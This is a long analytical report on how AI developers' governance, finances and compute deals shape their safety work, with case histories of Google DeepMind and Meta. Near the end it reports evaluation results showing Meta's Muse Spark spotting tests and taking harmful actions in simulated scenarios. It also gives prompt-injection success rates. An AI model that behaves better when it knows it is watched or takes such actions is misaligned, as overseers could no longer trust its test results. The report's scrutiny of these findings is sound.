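Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX have ordinary boards, with nothing equivalent to Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's Foundation, and their founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta, according to Webull, an investors' news feed. He is also the chief executive, so the person who would approve a risky release can outvote all other shareholders when they elect the board that oversees him.

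Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares that carry ten votes each and have long had about half of all the votes between them, but Sundar Pichai runs the company. The founders could replace him if they agreed, and nothing obliges them to listen to DeepMind's safety staff first. DeepMind once tried to get a board of its own but doesn't have one. SpaceX's listing in June 2026 concentrated power with Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times.

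Founders with this much control can resist investors who want more caution as easily as those who want faster releases. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who raised the subject at its annual meetings. Those shareholders had little chance of winning with Zuckerberg's votes against them.

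Extra votes for founders are also common in the industry. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Anthropic's founders have therefore kept roughly what many other founders keep. Unusually, though, they gave four board seats to people who work for neither them nor the investors.

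| Company | Who decides on a release | Who could overrule that person on paper | Who controls ordinary shareholder votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google's executives, under Pichai | Alphabet's board | Page and Brin, with about half |
| Meta | Zuckerberg and his executives | Meta's board, which Zuckerberg's votes elect | Zuckerberg, with about 60% |
| OpenAI | Altman or someone he designates | The Foundation's safety committee, or a new board that the Foundation appoints | The Foundation appoints all directors |
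| Anthropic | Amodei and his executives | The board, where the trust picks four of seven directors | The seven founders, with 50.1% |
| xAI | Musk and his executives | SpaceX's board | Musk has large voting power |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank ahead on formal checks in the table. They have these checks because their founders said they were building something dangerous and had to explain who would restrain them, not simply because they have no parent company. OpenAI also had to satisfy the state of California.

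### How long the money would last

A right to delay a model is less useful if the company can't afford the delay. Alphabet reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025 and Meta about $200 billion, both with large profits. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue at about $13 billion, but the public has no audited accounts to check this against because OpenAI has so far filed for its listing only confidentially. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion. xAI now shares its finances with SpaceX, which also has to fund rockets and satellites.

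Anthropic has grown so quickly since then that the 2025 figure is already misleading. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and a net loss of $104 billion. Of that loss, $94.3 billion came from accounting items that took no cash out of the company. For example, Anthropic had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and it had to record a larger debt for them as its value rose.

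Anthropic's underlying business roughly breaks even. According to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), it made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Mowshowitz puts its cash flow in the first half of the year at positive $3.9 billion.

The danger lies in what Anthropic has promised to pay in future. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June and about $132 billion on 30 September. Adding all of the $81.3 billion from the listing and the $26 billion from the private placement would bring the total to about $239 billion. The real figure must be somewhat lower, because existing shareholders sold some of the shares and the banks took fees. On 10 November, when Anthropic still expected to sell shares at a lower price, it estimated that it would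 receive $84.6 billion from the two sales, which would have left it with about $217 billion.

Anthropic's published total for spending commitments rose by about three-quarters during the autumn, partly because the figures covered different things. In September, *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters story carried by CNA, reported at least $518 billion, based on a draft prospectus. The first public filing left the total blank. Anthropic then gave $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, counting purchase commitments and leases that run as late as 2045, almost all of them for compute and the buildings and equipment around it. Its cash covers about a quarter of that.

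The due dates matter more than the total. Only $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, and Anthropic could pay that three times over without selling anything. But it has to pay about $447.5 billion by the end of 2030, according to figures from 2 November.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on sales. Anthropic spent about $5 billion on costs other than compute, such as wages and partners' fees, in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend $85 billion over the 17 quarters from October 2026 to the end of 2030. Revenue in the third quarter was about $17 billion. The table assumes that revenue stays at that level, halves or doubles, and that the company raises no more money.

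| Revenue per quarter | Cash at the start | Revenue to end of 2030 | Committed payments | Other costs | Left at end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8.5bn | $239bn | $145bn | $448bn | $85bn | −$149bn |
| $17bn | $239bn | $289bn | $448bn | $85bn | −$5bn |
| $34bn | $239bn | $578bn | $448bn | $85bn | $284bn |

If revenue never grew again, Anthropic would run out of money around the end of 2030. That assumption is pessimistic, since revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters. But Anthropic's other costs would probably rise too, and its committed payments may not cover all the compute it needs. In the third quarter it ran short of compute and bought $5 billion of extra capacity at prices well above those in its long-term contracts.

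If revenue halved, Anthropic would face a gap of about $149 billion. It could close part of the gap by exiting some deals, because about $213.8 billion of the total depends on cancellation rights or on conditions such as financing and permits. It might also borrow or sell more shares, though investors would be less willing by then.

Some of Anthropic's funding would also become more expensive if sales were slow. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a deal under which Anthropic can cover lease payments by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes to the chip company Broadcom. The interest rate is 9%, but it rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, a difference of about $1.7 billion a year on the full amount. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at a 15% discount. A safety team that asks for a long delay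 might therefore push Anthropic towards these penalties, though it is unclear how close the company is to missing the conditions.

The AI labs at Alphabet and Meta are far less exposed to a bad year in AI than stand-alone developers are, as long as their parent companies choose to fund them with advertising income.

### Buying compute from competitors

Much of what Anthropic owes will go to companies that build models of their own.

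| Supplier | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Amazon | $110bn | Until April 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | From November 2026 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | Through 2029 | Yes, with 90 days' notice from March 2027 |

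These four deals come to about $397 billion, or 44% of the $900.9 billion, if the total counts the SpaceX deal in full. Anthropic relies on Google more than the table suggests, because it also owes about $161 billion for equipment leased through Broadcom, which makes Google's specialised AI chips. If that equipment is mostly Google's chips, about 62% of the total depends on a competitor's computers or chip designs.

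Google, Amazon and Microsoft also own shares in Anthropic and sell Claude to their own customers. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that in April Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion, with an option to invest up to $20 billion more, and Anthropic agreed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's computers in the following decade. Money that Amazon invests can therefore return to it as payment for computing. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own, and that it would suffer if they cut off its compute or raised the price.

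A supplier is unlikely to do this casually. Google would lose a customer worth $121 billion and reduce the value of its own shares in Anthropic. A shortage in which each supplier serves its own lab first is more likely. Anthropic's safety researchers would then compete with their colleagues for a smaller supply.

Anthropic has started to lease computers more directly under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, in which outside companies provide the land and power and run the data centres. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* puts the lease payments at $125.2 billion over five years. The plan should reduce its competitors' power, but it makes Anthropic more responsible for paying for the equipment if demand falls.

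Income from rival AI developers also affects the conglomerates' own AI work. Google's chips serve both DeepMind and outside customers such as Anthropic, so a DeepMind safety team that wants more compute is asking Google to give up income from a rival lab. SpaceX could receive more from Anthropic by 2029 than the $75 billion it raised in its listing, and some of Anthropic's money could help pay for Grok.

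### What the filings leave out

A legal power may go unused for years, or fail when someone uses it. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but he was back within four days. Anthropic's filing and OpenAI's agreement with California cannot show whether trustees or committee members would hold to a decision that both staff and investors opposed. Aprill also says it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" because it doesn't have to publish much.

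A company also writes its prospectus to sell shares. The figures deserve some trust because the company can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, but it has a reason to sound like a normal business. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. He also notes that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to improve AI. If its directors believe that, they will find it hard to support any long pause that other companies don't join.

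The accounts don't show how much money or compute reaches safety staff. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives the most detailed breakdown of the compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. Serving paying customers took $2.38 billion and free access to Claude at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. That last figure includes alignment experiments and dangerous-capability evaluations, but Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose the split.

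The same figures give some idea of the sales a company may give up when it grants a safety team's request for compute. Anthropic earned $16.29 billion in that half-year on serving costs of $2.38 billion, or almost $7 for every dollar, and said that customers wanted more than it could supply. An experiment that used $10 million of compute could have cost the company up to $68 million in lost sales, if the same chips could have served customers.

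Wages are a much smaller expense. If Anthropic had 500 safety staff who cost $1 million a year each (both figures are invented), their $500 million would be about 0.7% of the $70.7 billion the company owes its suppliers in the year to September 2027. Dismissing all of them would save relatively little, so a company short of money has less reason to cut its safety staff than to cut the compute they use. If sales fell, safety researchers might even get more compute, because Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their machines, and customers would no longer need some of them.

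Outsiders know even less about the labs inside conglomerates than about stand-alone developers. Neither Alphabet nor Meta reported its AI lab separately in its 2025 accounts, so investors can't see what DeepMind costs, let alone what its safety teams receive. Anthropic had to disclose its compute bill because compute is most of what it buys. At Alphabet, a large cut in safety spending could go unnoticed among the costs of search, YouTube and the cloud business.

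## Case history: DeepMind inside Google

Alphabet's accounts contain little about how Google runs DeepMind, but the lab's founders, executives and staff have publicly described it in a good deal of detail. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and two of the lab's three founders still work there. Over those twelve years the lab has lost much of its autonomy, so its history gives some idea of what happens to safety staff when a parent company tightens control. But competition in AI also became much fiercer after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, which could have caused many of the same changes.

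### A sale with conditions

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build artificial general intelligence. Google paid £400 million for it, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026). The founders attached conditions to the sale. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, who worked on DeepMind's AI safety team until June 2026, quotes Hassabis as saying that the agreement ruled out any military or intelligence use of the lab's technology. Journalists reported at the time that Google had also agreed to set up an ethics board. Google never published a list of the board's members, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it met or what it decided.

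These promises constrained Google very little in 2014, because DeepMind had no product for an ethics board to hold back. The lab was best known for a program that had taught itself to play Atari games. Its staff also could not enforce the promises themselves, because normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If Google had broken the promises, the founders would have had to object.

### The attempt to break away

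The founders spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. Their proposals included nonprofit status for DeepMind. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing, as Parmy Olson reported in *The Wall Street Journal*.

Turner's longer account, *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), says the plan was to spin out DeepMind under a semi-independent board, and that Sundar Pichai refused. Turner wasn't part of those talks and relies on what others have written about them. Hassabis told his biographer that he had first wanted to guarantee safety in a "trustless" way, one that would work even if nobody involved acted in good faith. He later came to doubt that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis, and decided instead to build trust with Google's leaders so that he would be "at the table" when a safety question came up.

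Turner replies that a person at the table faces the same crisis with worse incentives, since he owns shares, has friends among his colleagues and identifies with the company. A board can also show its decisions to others, while a private conversation between two executives leaves no record. Both arguments have some force, but Hassabis reached his view after Pichai had refused him the alternative, so he may partly have been making the best of what was left.

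Little changed immediately for safety staff when the talks ended, but they lost the prospect of an authority outside Google's management that could hear their disagreements. From then on, their influence depended on Hassabis and on how much Pichai listened to him.

### From research lab to product lab

In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, Pichai merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI research group. He said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Fortune, 2023). Hassabis became chief executive of the combined lab, Google DeepMind. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, he told staff that the changes would help them develop more capable systems faster, and also "safely and responsibly".

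The merger put DeepMind's safety researchers in the organisation that built Gemini, Google's main AI model. They could now study a leading model while colleagues were still training it, which many of their peers could not do. They also came under the same pressure as those colleagues to release it. The pressure grew in October 2024, when Google moved the team behind the Gemini app into the lab, as The Decoder's *Google restructures AI efforts, moves Gemini back to DeepMind* reported. By August 2026 the app had more than 950 million monthly users.

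Early in 2024 Google also broke up RESIN, a responsible-AI team that reviewed AI projects against the company's AI principles, and moved part of it into the central trust and safety department. According to Dave's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, no one appeared to have lost a job, but some of his sources hadn't heard how the reviews would work afterwards. A Google spokesperson said the move put the team at the centre of the company's product reviews.

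In April 2024 Google moved the responsible-AI teams in its research division to DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* explained that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other teams had gone to trust and safety, where the company promised to invest more in testing. The arrangement, which lasted less than two and a half years, made sense in principle because it placed people who study models with those who build them, and people who check products with those who enforce product rules.

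### What the safety councils decide

DeepMind has two internal safety councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council reviews the lab's research, projects and collaborations, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. In March 2026 its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. The AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, looks at risks from much more capable systems and recommends safeguards.

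The councils also have a role in the Frontier Safety Framework, which DeepMind introduced in 2024 and has since revised. Its central idea is the "critical capability level", the point at which a model could do severe harm if the company added no safeguards. One such level concerns a model's ability to give serious help with a cyberattack. Evaluators test models against each level and set an alert threshold somewhat below it, so the company has time to react before a model reaches the level.

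When a model reaches the alert threshold, the lab draws up a response plan. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a suitable governance body has to approve the plan, such as one of DeepMind's two councils or a compliance council in Google's trust and safety department. If a model reaches the critical level, the lab has to make a written case that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level before releasing the model to the public. According to Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but, in the company's view, not the critical level, so Google began work on a response and kept the model on sale.

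Everyone in this process works for Google, so DeepMind has no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. Its councils can refuse to approve a plan, but the framework gives no one outside the company a vote, and Pichai can change who sits on the councils. In the Hindustan Times article *AI governance is never a solved problem*, Owen Larter, the lab's head of frontier policy, said DeepMind would keep revising the framework. That is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it also lets the company loosen its own rules.

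### Looser promises in 2025

Google published its AI principles in 2018 after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage. The principles ruled out certain uses, including weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. That year, DeepMind, Hassabis and Legg signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

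On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change, so this wasn't simply a case of a parent company overruling its lab. Under the new principles, Google weighs a project's benefits against its possible harms. Hassabis later said that nothing about the principles had changed, which Turner thinks is plainly untrue. Before the change, an employee who objected to a weapons project could point to a rule, but since then she has had to persuade managers that the harms outweigh the benefits, and those managers may know about a contract that she doesn't.

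Publishing research became harder at about the same time. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, from interviews with current and former researchers, that DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some former staff said the lab was especially reluctant to release papers that gave ideas to competitors or made Gemini look worse than other models. DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year, and its alignment researchers published a long summary of their work in July 2026. The summary is good evidence that the lab lets them publish, but outsiders can't tell whether it suppresses unflattering results because they don't see the papers that managers stop.

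The clearest lapse that year concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public in late March 2025 but published its model card about three weeks later, so users had the model before they had the evaluators' warnings. Critics found the first version of the card thin. Google said the delay was because the release was experimental. This was a weak excuse, since the public could already use the model and Google had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to report publicly on its models' risks.

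### The Pentagon agreement

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Turner's account of the preceding months is the most detailed description of how a safety researcher's objection moves through the company.

Turner began in January by objecting to Google's cloud contracts with US immigration agencies. The campaign widened in February, when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner posted in a DeepMind discussion channel, and about 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose a similar deal. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic in March. According to *The New York Times*, the brief added to some officials' doubts about relying on Google, so staff had some influence for a while. Senior managers meanwhile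 assured Turner that Google wouldn't sign.

Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract terms and a review body. The chief scientist would appoint the body's seven members, and Google Cloud would hold two seats. The body could only advise and could delay a contract by at most ten days, but if executives overruled it, all of the company's AI staff would learn about it in a yearly report. Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy managers assess the proposal. Their juniors liked it and said an answer would take months. The managers never answered, though Turner acknowledges there may have been a legitimate reason.

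IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that more than 580 employees, including some 20 directors and vice-presidents who signed openly, sent Pichai a letter asking him to reject classified work. Turner learned of the deal late at night from a group chat and says Google never announced it internally. On 1 May the US Department of War named Google among eight companies with such agreements, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

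People disagree about what the contract forbids. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that it restricts domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight and control". Turner argues that the restrictions are not binding because they are worded only as things the Pentagon "should not" do. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no veto over how the military used its models and little view of what it did with them. The lack of visibility is hard to address on a classified network, because safety teams normally find misuse by looking at how people use a model, and there they mostly can't.

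Turner resigned in June. So did René Mayrhofer, a security director for Android, who complained to colleagues that top managers had made such decisions without debate, according to Business Today (2026). Kirsch left in October, followed later that month by Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London. Liguori told the BBC that people were "scared of retaliation". Google replied that it had dedicated channels for raising concerns and strict rules against retaliation.

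Turner reports, however, that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, and concludes that Google's reviews do have force on some projects. Reviews may have more force on a drone contract because its use is obvious, whereas nobody reviewing a general licence for Gemini can know in advance what the Pentagon will do with it.

DeepMind's London staff have sought union recognition to gain leverage they lacked. Google declined to grant it voluntarily, so two unions applied to a UK arbitration body on 12 November to trigger a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which cites WIRED. Google says it has negotiated in good faith. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, wrote on 1 December that a vote was coming soon. The organisers want staff to have the right to refuse work on projects for ethical reasons.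 This would be the first contractual right of their own, since the founders' 2014 contract gave them none.

### A new chief and a move to global affairs

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis handed DeepMind over to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs it as a senior vice-president because Google abolished the lab's title of chief executive. Hassabis also became Alphabet's chief scientist. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis, neither of which includes the word "safety". Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the developer teams, and told staff that they had to "continue to move fast". Hassabis wrote that it was critical to get the next steps right for humanity.

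In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in California and cost the lab some independence. One called it a "small step" in a long trend. Google disputed this and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Some Google Cloud leaders welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment because they thought it would help sell the lab's work, according to a Reuters report relayed by Jungco in *Google Overhauls AI Leadership as Hassabis Steps Aside, Dean Leaves*.

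The appointment matters to safety staff because their influence on decisions since 2021 had come through Hassabis, who had given up on a formal structure and relied on his own involvement in those decisions. He still advises Pichai on AGI, but he no longer runs the lab, and his successor is responsible for shipping Gemini.

Later in August Google announced that the responsibility team would leave DeepMind for global affairs, the department that handles lobbying and public policy. The team's tests include checking whether models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Members worried about losing independence and access to the people who build the models, as Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reported.

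According to a Quartz report relayed by iXBT.com's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), King, who leads the team, responded that it would keep its access to DeepMind, its compute and its headcount, and that Google would continue to support publishing its research. Google said it made the move because bringing its safety and responsibility teams together would give them more influence over models and products. In 2024 it had moved such staff the other way, saying they needed to be near the models.

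King's assurances cover the most obvious things a team needs to run its tests, but not what happens to the results. The team now shares a department with lobbyists who are telling governments that Google has the risks under control, and a finding that Gemini could help someone make a weapon would be awkward for them. The move also helps the team, because its managers are no longer responsible for Gemini's release dates. Global affairs has reasons to want honest results too, since misleading a regulator could harm Google far more than a late launch would.

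Outsiders can easily check only the promise about publication. If the team publishes fewer or blander papers on Gemini's risks over the next year, that would support its members' fears, though a slow year could have other causes. In March, King co-chaired DeepMind's main review council. If she still does, one of its two co-chairs now works in the company's policy department.

### The alignment researchers since September

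Rohin Shah's alignment research team stayed in DeepMind, and in September Observer described Legg as the leader of the lab's technical AGI safety teams. The alignment team's frontier safety branch and the responsibility team both test for dangerous capabilities. Staff in two departments now have to agree on how to interpret the results, and the first manager who could settle a disagreement between them is near the top of Google.

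The alignment team has also lost people. Josh Engels left in late August for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Bilal Chughtai announced his resignation in September. Two departures in a few weeks are noticeable in a team that had a few dozen members in 2024. According to DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026), both said that companies in general were building more capable AI faster than anyone was learning to make it safe. The article doesn't report either of them blaming Google's ownership or the reorganisation. Engels had also turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both stand-alone developers.

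Turner's case is different because he resigned over a contract that DeepMind's researchers didn't negotiate and couldn't stop. Google appears to have left alignment research mostly alone while taking closer control of work that touches its products, contracts and dealings with governments. Alignment researchers cost little and rarely embarrass customers. They would face a harder test if they found a reason to hold back a Gemini model that Google badly wanted to release, but no public record describes such a case.

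### Pressure from Google or from the market

Companies without a parent did many of the same things in the same period.

| At Google DeepMind | Possible pressure from the parent | At companies without a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Google refuses independence, 2021 | Google wanted to keep control of the lab | No equivalent |
| Late model card, spring 2025 | Google wanted Gemini in its products | OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card |
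| Pentagon agreement, April 2026 | Google sells cloud services to the government | OpenAI signed a similar deal; Anthropic refused |
| Responsibility team leaves the lab, September 2026 | Pichai's reorganisation | OpenAI put its safety teams under its head of research in July 2026 |

Competition explains the late model card and the stricter publication rules at least as well as ownership does, and it also explains much of the August reshuffle. Google had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June 2026, and by early August the model had missed three release dates. The engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed a failure to prioritize coding abilities, and one said that Google's usual answer to something that isn't working is "a huge reorg". None of them blamed safety testing, so the delays don't show that evaluators were holding the model back.

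Google's other income should have reduced the pressure of this race. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model was nearly a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do well without it. But another DeepMind engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time because the lab needed to catch up. Google had the means to let DeepMind go slower but pushed it to go faster, which fits the theory that a company with an existing business to defend has more reason to hurry. Nolan's sources say Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic.

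It is harder to say whether Google's ownership of DeepMind explains the Pentagon deal, because OpenAI signed one without a parent company. But Turner warned managers in a memo that Google was vulnerable outside AI, through its many government contracts and its antitrust cases. A government has more ways to put pressure on a conglomerate. Refusing a deal hurt Anthropic too, but its founders could make that decision for their own models, while DeepMind's head could at most try to persuade Pichai.

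Google's 2021 refusal to give DeepMind independence is the best evidence that ownership itself mattered. Google ended the talks about eighteen months before ChatGPT appeared, when the AI race was slower and DeepMind had no consumer chatbot to rush out. But an independent DeepMind would still have needed someone to cover its large losses, and its new backers might have pressed it as hard as Google did. A board would not have guaranteed a different answer to the Pentagon either, since a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's board when OpenAI signed its Pentagon agreement.

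## Case histories: Meta, and xAI before and after SpaceX

Several executives were involved as Google tightened its control of DeepMind over twelve years. Meta and xAI have each had one leader throughout, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk respectively. Both companies also offer their AI to users of a social network. But Meta had tens of thousands of employees before it had an AI safety team, while xAI was still young when it joined a conglomerate in February 2026. If a company's form strongly shaped its safety work, xAI should have started to resemble Meta after the sale.

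### Meta's safety staff, 2019 to 2025

Meta set up a Responsible AI team in 2019 to look for problems such as bias in its models. In November 2023 The Information reported that the company had broken up the team, sending most members to the group that built generative AI products and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe AI. Press accounts described a team with little autonomy that had to negotiate with many other departments before it could change anything, so the break-up may not have reduced its power much. If those accounts are right, having to work through many departments can slow down a conglomerate's safety team as easily as it slows down a product launch.

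The next upheaval came after Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025. Two months later, Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in the data company Scale AI (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer and head of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs.

In October 2025 Wang cut about 600 jobs from the new unit, mainly in research, product and infrastructure groups. He spared the newest group, which was building Meta's most advanced models, and told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to make a decision. Press reports didn't single out safety researchers among those laid off. That month Meta also cut jobs in the department that reviews its products for risk, including compliance with a federal privacy order, and said automated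 checks could do much of these reviews.

Meta made these cuts while offering some AI researchers pay packages that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, so it wasn't short of money. This looks like the "winner-picking" that Stein described, because the parent company protected the staff it most wanted but not everyone who worked on AI or risk.

The safety researchers in Wang's labs now belong to a group named in its reports as Preparedness, Red Teaming and Alignment. Since March 2026 Meta has also had a separate AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba, who reports to the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth. Saba's unit supplies data to improve the models, so two different bosses oversee work that affects the models' behaviour.

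### Meta's two frameworks

Meta published its first frontier safety framework, the Frontier AI Framework, in February 2025. It covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. If a model could uniquely enable a catastrophe, Meta promised to stop developing it while it looked for ways to reduce the risk. If a model gave significant help toward a catastrophe but did not uniquely enable it, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk.

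The successor, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, came out in April 2026 and added loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. The label for the top level changed from "stop development" to "develop with mitigations". The practical change is smaller than the new label suggests, because Meta could also have resumed work under the old rules once it had reduced the risk. The new version also extends the top level to models that could contribute to a catastrophe while Meta is still developing them. Both versions limit Meta's promise to protect its most dangerous models from theft to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which gives managers some discretion.

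Under the new framework, a Director of Alignment and Risk, who works for chief AI officer Wang, runs the tests, writes the reports and carries out the risk assessments. One passage allows either of them to ask for more tests, demand stronger safeguards or approve a model. Another requires Wang's approval before a model is released. Read together, the two passages let the director delay a model by asking for more evidence, but Wang can overrule the director.

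Wang therefore builds the models, supervises the person who judges their risks and makes sure that person has enough staff, money and compute. NASA's safety offices had a similar weakness before the Columbia accident. Meta has other safeguards. Legal, policy and compliance staff helped review its first model under the new framework, a separate governance department checks risk management across the company, and the board oversees compliance.

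Meta is also writing a procedure for staff to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they prefer. Reports will go to the governance department, the director and the chief AI officer. An employee complaining about one of Wang's decisions would have to trust the governance department to act on it.

### What Meta published about Muse Spark

Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's labs, on 8 April 2026. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a safety report the same day, but the published version is dated 28 April, so people may have used the model for almost three weeks before they could read the full results. Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro was about as long.

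Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* is more than 150 pages long. Evaluators couldn't rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons, so they rated it "high" risk. After Meta trained the model to refuse such requests and added monitoring for persistent misuse, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". In one test of dangerous biology questions, the deployed system refused 98% of requests, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 59.2% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

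These tests also seem to have affected how Meta released the model. Its earlier Llama models were open-weight, so anyone could download them and remove their safeguards. Wang told Bloomberg that Muse Spark had triggered warnings during early training, particularly about biology. According to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*, the warnings made an open release untenable. Meta also had commercial reasons not to release the model openly, so the tests may have supported a decision it wanted to make anyway.

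Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model it had previously examined. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. Meta's researchers looked for this effect in 20 evaluations and found it in three, none of which measured dangerous capabilities. Kahn quotes the company's conclusion that this was "not a blocking concern for release".

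Meta has a reason to make its test results look good, and it has admitted to using specially tuned, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its benchmark scores. But the Muse Spark report includes several results that a company trying to look good would probably have left out. For example, in simulated situations that tempted models to take harmful actions, Muse Spark did so 47.7% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did.

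Three months later Meta released an update, Muse Spark 1.1, to outside developers as well as its own users. The table uses figures from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026).

| Test | Muse Spark, April | Muse Spark 1.1, July |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions in simulated situations | 47.7% | 1.1% |
| Attacks that succeeded through instructions hidden in data | 11.9% | 0.7% |
| Honest answers under pressure to lie | 89.1% | 95.7% |
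| Hacking exercises solved at the first attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| Score on a test of the model's awareness of its own situation | 29.3 | 55.1 |

The model behaved much better in the tests, but it also became a more capable hacker, so Meta could no longer rule out "high" cyber risk without safeguards. The change in the last row could explain part of the fall from 47.7% to 1.1% in the first, because a model that better understands its own situation may also be better at spotting a test.

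In April Meta named the chief AI officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the key decision-makers on the model's risk ratings. The governance section of the July report names no one, perhaps only because the document is shorter, but the omission makes responsibility harder to trace.

### The Muse agent and the people hired to secure it

Meta's framework covers catastrophes, but most of what can go wrong with a consumer product is much less serious. On 8 September 2026, Meta released Muse, an agent that operates apps on a user's behalf. The model that powers it is called Muse Spark.

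A week later, Zuckerberg said in a post on X that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his argument that companies need no outside push to be careful, because they face liability for harm and people won't use agents that ignore their wishes. This is close to Shavell's theory of liability. Meta is worth more than $1.5 trillion, so it could pay large damages for harm it caused.

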